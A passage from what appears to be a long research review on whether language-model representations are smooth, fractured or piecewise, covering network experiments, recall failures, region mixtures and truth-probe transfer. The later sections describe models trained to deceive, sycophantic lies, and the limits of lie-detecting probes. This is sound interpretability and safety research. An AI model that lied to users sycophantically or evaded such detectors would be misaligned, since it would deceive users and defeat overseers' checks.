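The evolved network is also wired more sparsely. Even in its layered version, most of the possible connections are absent, while the trained network can use them all. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved wiring, randomised the remaining weights and trained the network again. Gradient descent now produced partly organised features, many of them symmetric, though the result depended heavily on the training settings. They also started from a densely connected network and repeatedly removed neurons whose pictures nearly duplicated another neuron's, retraining each time. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons had clearer, more symmetric pictures.

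To score such networks, they changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass. Three standard pruning methods scored zero at the same network size, while theirs scored above zero on all three test images. The score also fell quickly when they used more or fewer layers than was best for an image. The score is a rough measure of organisation, because a weight with no effect on the picture would also pass.

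Sheppard and colleagues left the wiring alone and changed the training objective. They added a second network that tries to compress the main network's activity and rebuild it. The main network then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuild}}$$

where the first term measures errors in the picture, the second measures errors in the rebuilt activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In one version, the second network has to squeeze each neuron's entire activation picture through a bottleneck of only two numbers. A symmetric or repetitive picture survives this better than an irregular one. The second network learns only from the activity it already rebuilds best. Otherwise, it would gradually adapt to the irregular activity and stop putting pressure on the main network to change it.

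Gradient descent then produced butterfly networks whose neurons matched the symmetry of the wings much better. This didn't work from every random starting point, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The same method also helped a small transformer learn division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. With the extra pressure, the transformer needed a median of 8,000 training steps to solve problems it had not seen, compared with 98,000 without it.

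These two studies make it hard to blame gradient descent itself for disorderly networks. Kumar and colleagues had limited their claim to its conventional use, with a fixed design and a single target, and had suggested that pruning or a well-chosen penalty might help. The studies support them on a narrower point, because ordinary training on these pictures produced disorderly networks, and avoiding them required a deliberate change.

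The most serious objection, I think, is that each network learns only one picture. A network that draws a single skull gains little from a general rule about skulls. A language model is trained on countless texts that share the same regularities, and the circles of months show that it can learn shared structure from them. Kumar and colleagues accept that this might matter. They propose training one network to draw two skulls, then four, eight, and eventually trillions, and they say it might at some point switch to a single representation of symmetry. They think more examples might also just produce more fracture with fewer errors.

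### Signs of fracture in language models

Their evidence about language models is mostly behavioural. They asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. They take this as clear evidence that GPT-3 used different algorithms to add office supplies and animals. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake.

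Behaviour is weaker evidence about mechanism than they suggest. GPT-3 could have used one adding mechanism for both questions and passed it a wrong number for the geese, much as "@@" disrupted the smooth line-break mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Their newer examples come from GPT-4o in spring 2025. In all three trials, the model correctly replaced the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list. It failed all three times with the words of "I am coming for tomorrow that way", because it also changed the second word. But replacing "I" with "you" makes "am" ungrammatical, a problem that doesn't arise with a list of numbers. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and read the error as a hint that grammar and instruction-following are entangled. A list of unrelated words would have been a better comparison. In another test, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with one extra thumb but not an ape's.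 This could mean that the model has two separate procedures for adding a thumb, or just that it represents ape hands poorly.

Sheppard and colleagues also cite other researchers' findings that models reason much less well under unfamiliar conditions, such as arithmetic in base 9. They cite studies of models' internals too, which suggest that models often do ordinary arithmetic with a collection of heuristics. For newer models, they point to a 2026 finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 per cent less well after changes to a prompt that didn't affect its meaning. They say the more striking evidence comes from older or smaller models.

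Supporters of the hypothesis explain the improvement by saying that a model can become accurate across a whole domain and remain fractured inside, as the skull network did. That may be true, but if wrong answers are evidence of fracture and right answers are compatible with it, only evidence from inside the model can show that the hypothesis is wrong. Sheppard and colleagues accept that the field needs better measures of fracture.

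### Facts that a model recalls only in some settings

Failures of recall look like more direct evidence of fragmentation, since a fact should be the same however someone asks for it. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) collects several examples and argues that models often learn separate copies of a concept that appears in different forms.

The most famous example is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2024. A model that learns "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". Suppose a model's training text mentions Ruth Casey only in sentences of the form "The mayor of this town is Ruth Casey". The model may be able to name the town's mayor but unable to say which town Ruth Casey runs.

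Other failures depend on language or context. Goldman and colleagues (2025) tested frontier models on facts that appear in only one language's Wikipedia, and the models consistently failed to recall them in other languages. Ifergan and colleagues had earlier counted the facts that models with about 7 billion parameters knew in at least one language, and found more than three times as many as the models knew in the average language. Calderon and colleagues (2026) found many facts that frontier models could recite correctly in a passage resembling Wikipedia but not in answer to a question.

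Not all of these results apply equally to current models. Howe and Wingate describe the reversal curse as well replicated and count it among the failures of frontier models, and the finding about questions dates from 2026. Goldman and colleagues' result covers only models that answer without reasoning first. A model that reasons in writing could recall a fact in the original language and then translate it, which would produce the right answer even if the model still couldn't recall the fact directly in the second language.

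Recall failures can also have causes other than fracture. Training on "A is B" gives a model practice in predicting B after A but not A after B, so it may learn only a one-way link. Fracture in Kumar and colleagues' sense requires redundant pieces, such as a separate link for each direction. A model with both links would answer questions in both directions correctly, and the split would show only if someone changed one answer and the other stayed the same.

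The failure on questions is open to a similar reading. Howe and Wingate say the model has stored the fact but can't retrieve it. A single stored copy that a question fails to reach would produce the same behaviour as separate copies for separate contexts. In a language with a different script, the model might also fail to recognise a name and so never look up the fact. The recall failures show that a model's knowledge is less uniformly available than the smooth view might suggest, but they don't show whether the fault lies in how the model stores a fact or in how it retrieves it.

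### Looking inside language models

One way to separate these explanations is to disturb a fact in one setting and see what else changes. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) does this with models including OLMo-2-7B. It disturbs the model's use of a fact in one kind of task, such as a country's official language in a multiple-choice question, and measures how performance changes on other combinations of fact and task. The measure corrects for guessing, so 25 per cent accuracy on multiple-choice questions counts as zero.

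The meaning of such a change depends on where it occurs. If disturbing the fact in a multiple-choice question also disrupts it in an open question, the two tasks probably share a stored copy, as we would expect if the representation were unified. If the disturbance disrupts an unrelated fact, the two facts are entangled. Averaging over both kinds of change could therefore make a well-shared representation look badly entangled.

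*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) contradicts the entanglement half of the hypothesis. It considers text that depends on several independent parts, each with its own state, and argues that a transformer tracks each part in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. With five parts of three states each, a record of every combination needs $3^5 = 243$ dimensions, while separate records need only $5 \times (3-1) = 10$. Separate records lose no information as long as the parts are independent given the text so far. Many edge cases break that condition because they arise where two properties interact. A model that keeps different concepts separate could also still have a fragmented representation of each one.

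Even supporters of the hypothesis are unsure how far it applies to language models. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316*, Stanley says he would bet that these models have the problem, but thinks more evidence is needed to be sure. Sheppard and colleagues accept that the orderly activation manifolds for counting, weekdays and colours suggest good representations of those topics. They propose that the amount of training data could explain the mixed evidence. Topics with plenty of data may come close to a unified representation, while those with little data remain fractured, because many more functions fit a small set of examples and many of those functions are irregular.

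If so, fracture is most likely in rare cases, especially those that are also isolated. The months in Karkada and colleagues' experiment were not isolated, because other words still connected them after the direct links were gone.

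## The view that a representation is many smooth pieces

If the amount of data decides how orderly a representation becomes, one model's representations could be smooth on some topics and fractured on others. The intermediate view goes further and holds that activation space consists of many regions, that activations vary simply inside each region, and that no single smooth surface runs through them all. Related ideas appear in research on stable regions, where small changes to an activation barely affect the output, and on truth directions that work for some kinds of statement but not others.

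A flat map of the whole Earth distorts it, but an atlas page that covers one county is nearly exact, and the pages fit together because they all show the same globe. A model's regions might fit together in the same way, and then the "pieces" would only be a convenient way to describe one curved surface. Or the regions might be separate, each with its own layout. Only separate regions would contradict the smooth view, and much of the evidence for regions fits a single curved surface equally well.

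### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, give the most developed version of the view. They use a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical method from the 1990s that describes a cloud of points as many overlapping blobs, each stretched along a few directions of its own. An activation $x$ in region $k$ has the form

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

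Here $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_k$ are its local directions, $z$ gives the activation's position along them, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The directions change from one region to the next, whereas in the linear representation hypothesis every input shares the same list of concept vectors.

The mixture then works out how likely it is that an activation belongs to each region:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}, \qquad C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$$

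The weight $\pi_k$ is the region's overall share of activations, $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve in many dimensions, and $C_k$ describes the region's shape, including the noise $\Psi$. The most probable region isn't always the one with the nearest centre. Suppose region A has its centre at (0, 0), with a typical spread of 5 units horizontally and 1 vertically, while region B has its centre at (5, 4) and a typical spread of 1 in both directions. The point (5, 0) is closer to B's centre, but it is one typical spread from A's centre and four from B's, so with equal weights the formula gives A a probability of 99.7 per cent.

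Shafran and colleagues fitted 12 of these mixtures, each to 100 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 2B. The mixtures had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten local directions in each. Some regions were narrow. One contained little except the word "National", and its local directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Others were broad, such as a region for film and television genres. Moving an activation towards the centre of that region promoted words like "thriller" and "sitcom", and one of the region's local directions promoted "detective" and "spy".

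Larger themes covered several regions. Happiness and surprise, for example, had separate regions in a wider neighbourhood of emotions. Of the 670 regions the researchers checked, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, though only 20 per cent shared it with all three. If the regions were pages of an atlas, one would expect neighbouring regions to have related meanings.

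### How useful the regions are

Shafran and colleagues compared their mixture with sparse autoencoders, whose vectors are the same in every region. They measured how much of each reconstruction, by size, came from parts that people or a language model judged interpretable. The average was 0.96 for the mixture and 0.29 for the autoencoders. However, the tests for the two methods differed. An autoencoder vector passed if its existing description fitted the text. The mixture's local part passed if the activation's nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept that distant ones lacked. The mixture also had only two parts, the centre and the offset from it, and the comparison covered only 50 activations per method.

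Another test measured whether changing a selected part of an activation changes one specific thing, such as the continent the model associates with a city. On Gemma, the mixture scored 85.7 for continents, compared with 71.7 for sparse autoencoders. Using only the centres gave almost the same result for continents, but it cut the score from 80 to 39 for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. An activation's region can therefore carry one kind of information while its position within the region carries another.

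The strongest competing method on this benchmark was DAS, which uses labelled examples to learn a single subspace for all cases. It beat the mixture in six of eight comparisons. DAS has an advantage because it trains directly on the property it looks for, but its success shows that a property can have a shared subspace even when activations fall into distinct regions.

To steer a model, Shafran and colleagues moved an activation part of the way to a region's centre, replacing $x$ with $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu$. They tried 15 values of $\alpha$, and a language model scored the resulting text for fluency and for how well it expressed the region's theme. On Gemma, the median score was roughly double that of the two main baselines, sparse autoencoders and the average difference in activations between texts with and without a concept. On Llama, it was about a third higher, except at one of the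 two layers. Prompting the model with the concept worked better than any of these, as did ReFT-r1, a steering method trained on labelled examples. Adding more regions to the mixture did not consistently improve steering.

### Where the space of tokens stops being smooth

Shafran and colleagues assume that regions exist and measure how useful they are. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) directly test the smooth alternative in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that enter the first layer, lie on or near a smooth surface with the same number of dimensions everywhere.

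Their test counts how many other tokens lie within a distance $r$ of a given token. Doubling $r$ roughly doubles the count if the tokens lie along a line and quadruples it if they fill a flat sheet. In general, on a smooth surface of dimension $d$,

$$N(r) \propto r^d, \qquad \log N(r) = d \log r + \text{constant}$$

so a graph of the two logarithms is a straight line with slope $d$. A sudden change of slope counts against a smooth surface. The researchers also allow for a thickened surface, such as a long, narrow strip, which looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away. Its slope can fall as $r$ grows but never rise, so a rising slope counts against both shapes.

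A rejection may mean that the surface has a singularity, a point where it never looks flat however far one zooms in, such as the tip of a cone or the pinch between two sausages in a chain. The surface may also be smooth but bend very tightly, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

Robinson and colleagues count a rejection when a result at least as extreme would occur less than once in 1,000 times on a smooth surface. With so many tokens, some would reach that threshold by luck:

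| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Expected by chance at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 |

The paper describes its smallest p-values as accounting for multiple testing. If the same correction applies to every token, chance explains almost none of these failures. If it doesn't, chance could explain most of them, but not all, because seven tokens, with at least one in each model, have p-values low enough to survive a standard correction for the number of tests. Those seven are enough to reject a surface that is gently curved everywhere, but they are too few, out of about 164,500 tokens, to suggest a space broken into pieces.

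Robinson and colleagues also argue that the number of dimensions varies from place to place, which can't happen on a single connected smooth surface. In GPT-2, the small-scale estimate was 20 or lower for a quarter of tokens and 531 or higher for another quarter. These estimates may be unreliable, though, because the lower quartile, median and upper quartile for Llemma were all 4,096, the largest value possible in that model.

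The practical prediction concerns prompts that mean the same thing. "Affect" is one of the tokens that fail the test in GPT-2. If "influence" is not, the theory predicts less stable answers to "How does rain affect crops?" than to "How does rain influence crops?" Robinson and colleagues support the prediction with a theorem. Let $w$ be the length of the input in tokens, $m$ the number of output tokens collected, $\ell$ the length of each embedding, and $d$ the dimension of a smooth surface that contains all the tokens. Singularities persist into the output of almost every possible transformer if

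$$\frac{2wd}{\ell} < m \le w$$

For Mistral, with $w = \ell = 4{,}096$ and an estimated $d$ of 48, 97 output tokens are enough. The theorem shows that the irregular shape survives, but not that it changes the answer noticeably. Robinson and colleagues didn't compare the answers to such pairs of prompts, so the instability remains a prediction.

Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, looked for pieces in the last layer's activations. They took 500 texts from each of six sources, including film reviews, tweets and news articles, and trained a set of small models to divide the activations among themselves. In Llama 3.2 1B, the pieces had between 2 and 16 dimensions, and texts from similar sources tended to share a piece. But Li and Sarwate fixed the number of pieces at five beforehand, so their experiment couldn't have shown that one piece was enough.

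### Compact and shallow mechanisms side by side

Pieces can also be mechanisms instead of places. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a philosophical account of this. They think of understanding as seeing connections, and distinguish three tiers:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet's internal signal for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to descriptions in several languages and to pictures.
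- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes, as the Othello model does with the board.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. A small network trained on clock-like arithmetic, for example, learned to add numbers by combining rotations around circles, which gave correct answers for sums it had never seen.

A model that reaches a higher tier still has the simpler mechanisms from the tiers below. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix of mechanisms" that work in parallel, and they compare its output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary in expertise. The Othello model tracks the board, but it also has neurons that favour edge squares late in the game and rules that apply only after particular moves. It seems to use the board representation less in the final moves, possibly because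 simpler rules are good enough by then.

A poor mechanism can also override a good one. Beckmann and Queloz cite work on logical arguments in which researchers found a circuit that processes an argument's form correctly. Other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override this circuit, so the model is less likely to accept a valid argument with an odd premise such as "All apples are vegetations". A model could therefore fail on an unusual case even though it has a general rule that covers that case.

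Supporters of this view cite Merullo and colleagues (2025) as broader evidence. Their study separated weights that matter for many inputs from weights within the same model that matter for only a few. Removing the more specialised weights made the model worse at reciting text word for word and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we should ask which mechanisms a particular model uses for a particular task, rather than how well language models understand in general. The Othello endgame suggests asking this about particular cases within a task too. But Beckmann and Queloz's argument doesn't show that activation space has separate regions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two pathways for addition run at the same time on the same sum, and two mechanisms could just as well read from one smooth surface.

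### What would count against the view

With enough pieces, one can fit any data. Take a perfectly smooth circle of radius 1 and replace it with $n$ equal straight segments. The largest gap between the circle and a segment is

$$1 - \cos(\pi/n) \approx \frac{\pi^2}{2n^2}$$

which is about 0.05 for 10 segments and 0.0005 for 100. The fit becomes excellent, although the circle has no pieces at all. The way the error shrinks is more informative. If the data consisted of seven separate flat pieces, the error would drop steeply up to seven and then level off, while on the circle it keeps falling.

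Shafran and colleagues' reconstruction errors are mixed evidence on whether the representation has a fixed number of pieces. In layer 6 of Gemma, each doubling of the number of regions reduced the error by about 7 per cent between 1,000 and 8,000 regions, and by about 6 per cent between 8,000 and 32,000. That looks more like a continuous curve being divided more finely than a fixed set of separate pieces. In layer 18, the reduction per doubling fell from about 5 to about 2 per cent, so the number of pieces may have a natural limit there. If a few dozen regions fitted a broad sample of text as well as thousands do, that would count against the view that there are many pieces.

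McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, divide a region only while they can still find separate clusters in it, instead of choosing the number of pieces in advance. They stop when the region's points form one connected patch with few dimensions. They built this procedure to choose practice problems for training language models, but it also guards against needless pieces, because it could stop at the first region without dividing it.

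Borders between regions should also correspond to differences in meaning. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts, scores a region by its average probability $R_k$ on texts that contain a concept minus its average on texts that don't. The score is near 1 if the region's border closely follows the concept and near 0 if the two are unrelated. A concept spread evenly over ten regions would give each a score of at most 0.1, so broad themes should be tested by adding up the scores of a whole neighbourhood of regions. If even these totals stayed near zero for the concepts a task depends on, the borders would probably be artefacts of the fitting.

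The findings should also hold when the number of regions changes. *Through the LENS* (2026) applies the same kind of mixture to a model that handles images and text. With fewer regions, a larger share of them combined images and text, but the trend from layer to layer was the same for every number of regions tested.

Even meaningful regions could be parts of one curved surface. In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, Javidnia (2026) grouped the activations of Llama 3.2 3B into clusters with their own local directions, and translated directions between neighbouring clusters. A direction translated around a loop of clusters could come back changed, so no single set of directions fits the whole layer. The same thing happens on a smooth globe. Someone could carry an arrow pointing north from the equator to the North Pole, come down to the equator a quarter of the way round the world, and walk along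 it back to the start. The arrow would then point along the equator, even though they never turned it. Javidnia's result is therefore evidence against one flat layout, but not against a curved one. Gaps between regions, or neighbouring regions whose local directions disagree sharply where they meet, would be evidence for islands.

Combinations of concepts are another problem for this view. The additive formula represents a new pair, such as French and volcanoes, by adding two existing vectors. A mixture that places each activation in one region needs either a region for that pair or a local direction for one concept inside the other's region. Giving every pair its own region is impractical, because even 1,000 concepts form far more pairs than 32,000 regions could cover. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) mentions a proposed compromise in which an activation is a sum of points from several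 low-dimensional surfaces. This keeps the curved pieces, but several of them can contribute to the same activation.

This view is hardest to test on edge cases, because a mixture describes only activations like those used to fit it. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture may assign a rare activation to the nearest region even when no region fits, and that adding regions doesn't guarantee a better result. A large error for the year 1900 could mean that the model stores century years separately, or only that the sample contained too few of them.

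## Whether a probe trained on ordinary cases works on unusual ones

Probes test rare cases more directly than a mixture of regions does. Researchers train a probe on ordinary cases of a task and try it on unusual ones. If it still works on those, the two kinds of case share at least a direction in the model's representations.

Researchers have run this test most thoroughly on truth, partly because statements are easy to label as true or false. Ordinary statements are also easy to turn into unusual cases by adding "not", joining them to other statements, or giving the model a reason to lie. Negated sentences are common in English, but they were unusual for the first truth probes, which weren't trained on them.

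### Probes that failed on the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a method that Azaria and Mitchell published the same year. They gave LLaMA 30B true and false statements about subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements, and recorded an activation near the end of each statement. They trained small neural networks, which are more flexible than linear probes, to tell true statements from false. On subjects left out of training, these probes were 69 to 97 per cent accurate.

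But the probes did worse than guessing on negated scientific facts. Their accuracy was only 37 to 41 per cent on statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", compared with about 82 per cent on the original statements and about 50 per cent for guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. They concluded that the original probes had probably found some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not more widely.

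A score below chance is more informative than a score at chance. A probe that picks up nothing relevant would be right about half the time. One that is wrong on most negated statements is detecting something related to truth, but with the sign reversed. For example, it might be detecting whether "earth" and "orbits the sun" belong together, which doesn't change when someone inserts "not".

### Two directions instead of one

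Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversal with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement about topic $i$ as

$$a = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

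Suppose $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 3)$. Call affirmative statements domain A and negated statements domain B.

1. In A, truth moves an activation by $t_G + t_P = (1, 3)$. If the noise is equal in every direction, the best linear probe for A has the weights (1, 3).
2. This probe gives a true statement in A a score of $1 \times 1 + 3 \times 3 = 10$, measured from the topic's average.
3. In B, truth moves an activation by $t_G - t_P = (1, -3)$. The same probe now gives a true statement $1 - 9 = -8$, so it takes true statements for false ones.
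4. A probe with the weights (1, 0) gives true statements a score of 1 in both domains.

A failed transfer therefore doesn't show that no shared direction exists, even when the failure is a complete reversal. Training on A alone favours the second axis because it separates A's statements three times as widely as the first. For any two directions,

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2$$

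so under the same assumption about noise, a probe from A reverses on B whenever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$.

When Bürger and colleagues trained on both kinds of statement, the general direction separated true from false in both, including on topics left out of training. A classifier built on it was 94 per cent accurate on unseen topics, about the same as an ordinary linear probe trained on the same mixture. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which neither had been trained on, the classifier was 75 per cent accurate and the ordinary probe 70 per cent. On 104 replies that Llama 3 8B gave in role-playing scenarios, such as one where an estate agent hides a termite problem, the classifier was 95 per cent accurate and the ordinary probe 79 per cent. So the direction works on new forms of statement, but not reliably on all of them.

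Some probes may transfer to new cases only because the wording is similar. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks this with a classifier that uses only the words of a statement, not the model's activations. After training on affirmative and negated statements about cities, this classifier scored 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, while the activation probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. Without such a check, a perfect transfer is harder to interpret. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly identified the model's lies about science and history. The study used only 12 facts per subject and warns that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the lies.

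### When ordinary cases fit two properties equally well

The reversal on negated statements is one case of a general problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

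With an ally, the true bit and the answer the task requires are always the same. A truth probe trained only on allies is therefore identical to a required-answer probe trained on them, because both use the same activations and labels. With a rival, the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the required answer add up to 1, whatever the model represents.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it deceived the rival every time. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still readable, although the low score alone might suggest that the model had hidden it or stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and since the prompt states the bit, it may just have read a copy from the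 prompt. The result doesn't show that the model used the truth.

In another test, two truth probes for Llama 3.1 8B were both 100 per cent accurate on allies held out of training. One probe came from the prompt under test and the other from a slightly different prompt. On the same rival trials, the probe from the prompt under test had an AUROC of 0.080, while the other had an AUROC of 0.986. Testing on more allies would not have shown which probe worked on rivals.

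Leap years pose the same problem. A probe trained only on years from 1901 to 2099 could detect either "leap year" or "divisible by four", because the two coincide throughout that range. If the probe misclassifies 1900, the model may still represent leap years correctly. Only training data that includes labelled century years can distinguish the two properties.

### How transfer depends on layer and difficulty

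Bürger and colleagues chose a single layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, on nine tasks that require different amounts of work:

| Task | What the model has to check | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Lima is in Peru. |
| F1 | One negated fact | Lima is not in Kenya. |
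| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Lima is in Peru and Oslo is in Norway. |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Peru: Lima, Cusco. |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 1 of these is in Peru: Lima, Oslo, Rome, Cairo, Delhi. |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Peru and 1 in Italy: Lima, Cusco, Rome, Oslo, Cairo, Delhi. |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
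| A2 | Two operations | (9 + 3) × 6 = 72 |
| A3 | Three operations | (2 × 5) − (9 / 3) = 7 |

A probe trained on F0 was almost perfect on F0 from layer 4 onwards, but its AUROC on the negated facts of F1 was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both.

The relative strength of the two directions explains this change. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation in the activations and the general direction for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied in Llama 3 8B, each accounted for about 33 per cent. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more. Probes stopped reversing at roughly the point where the general direction became the stronger one, as this explanation predicts. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional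 picture captures a transitional stage in the model's processing. A researcher who tests only layer 7 would therefore see a much more fragmented representation of truth than one who tests layer 25.

Transfer got worse as the tasks required more steps. A probe trained on F3 was almost perfect on F3 but had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4. The model can solve F3 without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the named country. That shortcut fails for longer lists, and probe performance dropped as soon as a list had three cities. In arithmetic, a probe trained on A2 scored below 0.65 on A3. Yet a probe trained on the one-step sums of A1 averaged 0.96 on the factual tasks F0 to F2, so the model represented truth about simple sums more like truth about cities than truth about longer sums.

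Part of this decline may come from statements for which the model did not work out the answer, or did not store it in a form that a linear probe can read. Even a probe trained on F4 itself reached only 0.82, so only the gap between 0.57 and 0.82 suggests different directions. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, and their harder statements were also longer. Similarly, if a leap-year probe fails on 1900, the model may not have applied the century rule.

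Changing the prompt can also change the truth directions. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it made the directions for F0 to F2 nearly perpendicular to those for the bare statement. Adding only the question left them close to the original ones. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists other studies in which paraphrases and typing errors disrupted truth probes. If the unusual cases in a test are also worded differently, researchers can easily attribute a probe's failure to the cases when the wording caused it.

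Contradictions and paradoxes are unusual in another way, because some are neither plainly true nor false. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, trained probes on Gemma 3 4B to tell coherent statements from puzzles such as "This sentence is false". The best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on families of puzzles left out of training, compared with at most 0.54 for classifiers that used only length or wording. This suggests that quite different puzzles share some structure. However, the study had only 85 prompts, and every coherent statement was written as a control for a puzzle, so the probe may have detected the controls rather than coherence.

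### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ran the widest comparison of this kind, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. They collected true and false statements of five types:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as what follows from "if A then B"
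- fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
- ethical, about whether an action is wrong

They added datasets for two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a fictional expert's biography and preferred answer. They kept cases in which the model abandoned its first answer to agree with the expert, and paired each with a case in which the expert had preferred the model's first answer. In the other dataset, the user tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against what the user expects and counts as a lie.

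Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data, and probes for the five types of truth generally worked well on one another's data. On both kinds of lie they scored about 0.55, barely above chance. A probe trained on the pretend-dishonesty data scored about 0.28 on the five types, partly because true statements are labelled as lies in that data, the reverse of the labelling elsewhere. A single probe trained on all the data worked about as well in each domain as the best individual probe.

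Ying and colleagues conclude that language models have general truth directions, domain-specific ones, and ones that only some domains share. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. It reconciles the older findings, because a model can have a general truth direction even if a probe trained on one domain relies on one specific to that domain.

The success of the joint probe is weaker evidence for common structure than it looks. Suppose truth moves activations by (1, 0) in domain A and by (0, 1) in domain B. The domains have nothing in common, yet a probe with the weights (1, 1) gives true statements a score of 1 in both. More generally, let $d_1, \dots, d_k$ be the shifts that truth produces in $k$ domains. As long as no shift is a combination of the others, some set of weights $w$ satisfies

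$$w \cdot d_i = 1 \quad \text{for every } i$$

Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 dimensions at each layer, which is more than enough for each of ten domains to have its own shift in a separate direction. A probe that adds up these shifts gets a weaker signal from each one. If the $k$ shifts are perpendicular and equally long, the probe picks up only $1/\sqrt{k}$ of each, or about a third with ten domains.

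Testing a probe on a domain left out of its training can distinguish a shared direction from a patchwork of separate ones, because a patchwork has no direction for the new domain. The five types of truth pass this test, since probes trained on only one type also worked on the others. Sycophantic lies fail it, because a probe detected them reliably only after training on examples. Ying and colleagues warn that a new kind of deception could evade even a broadly trained detector. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, an earlier paper by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), gives better support for broad training. As Ying and colleagues summarise it, probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 per cent of their accuracy on others, while training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer across tasks.

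### Comparing the directions of two probes

Researchers often compare two probes by the angle between them. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for probes that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Some earlier studies found that truth probes for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, and others took this as a sign that models have separate notions of truth. Ying and colleagues also found nearly perpendicular probes for most pairs of domains, but some of these probes still worked almost perfectly on the other domain. The definitional probe, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements.

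Ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, although activations vary noticeably along only a small fraction of them. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions have almost no effect on its scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each dimension by how much the test data vary along it, using a measure called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

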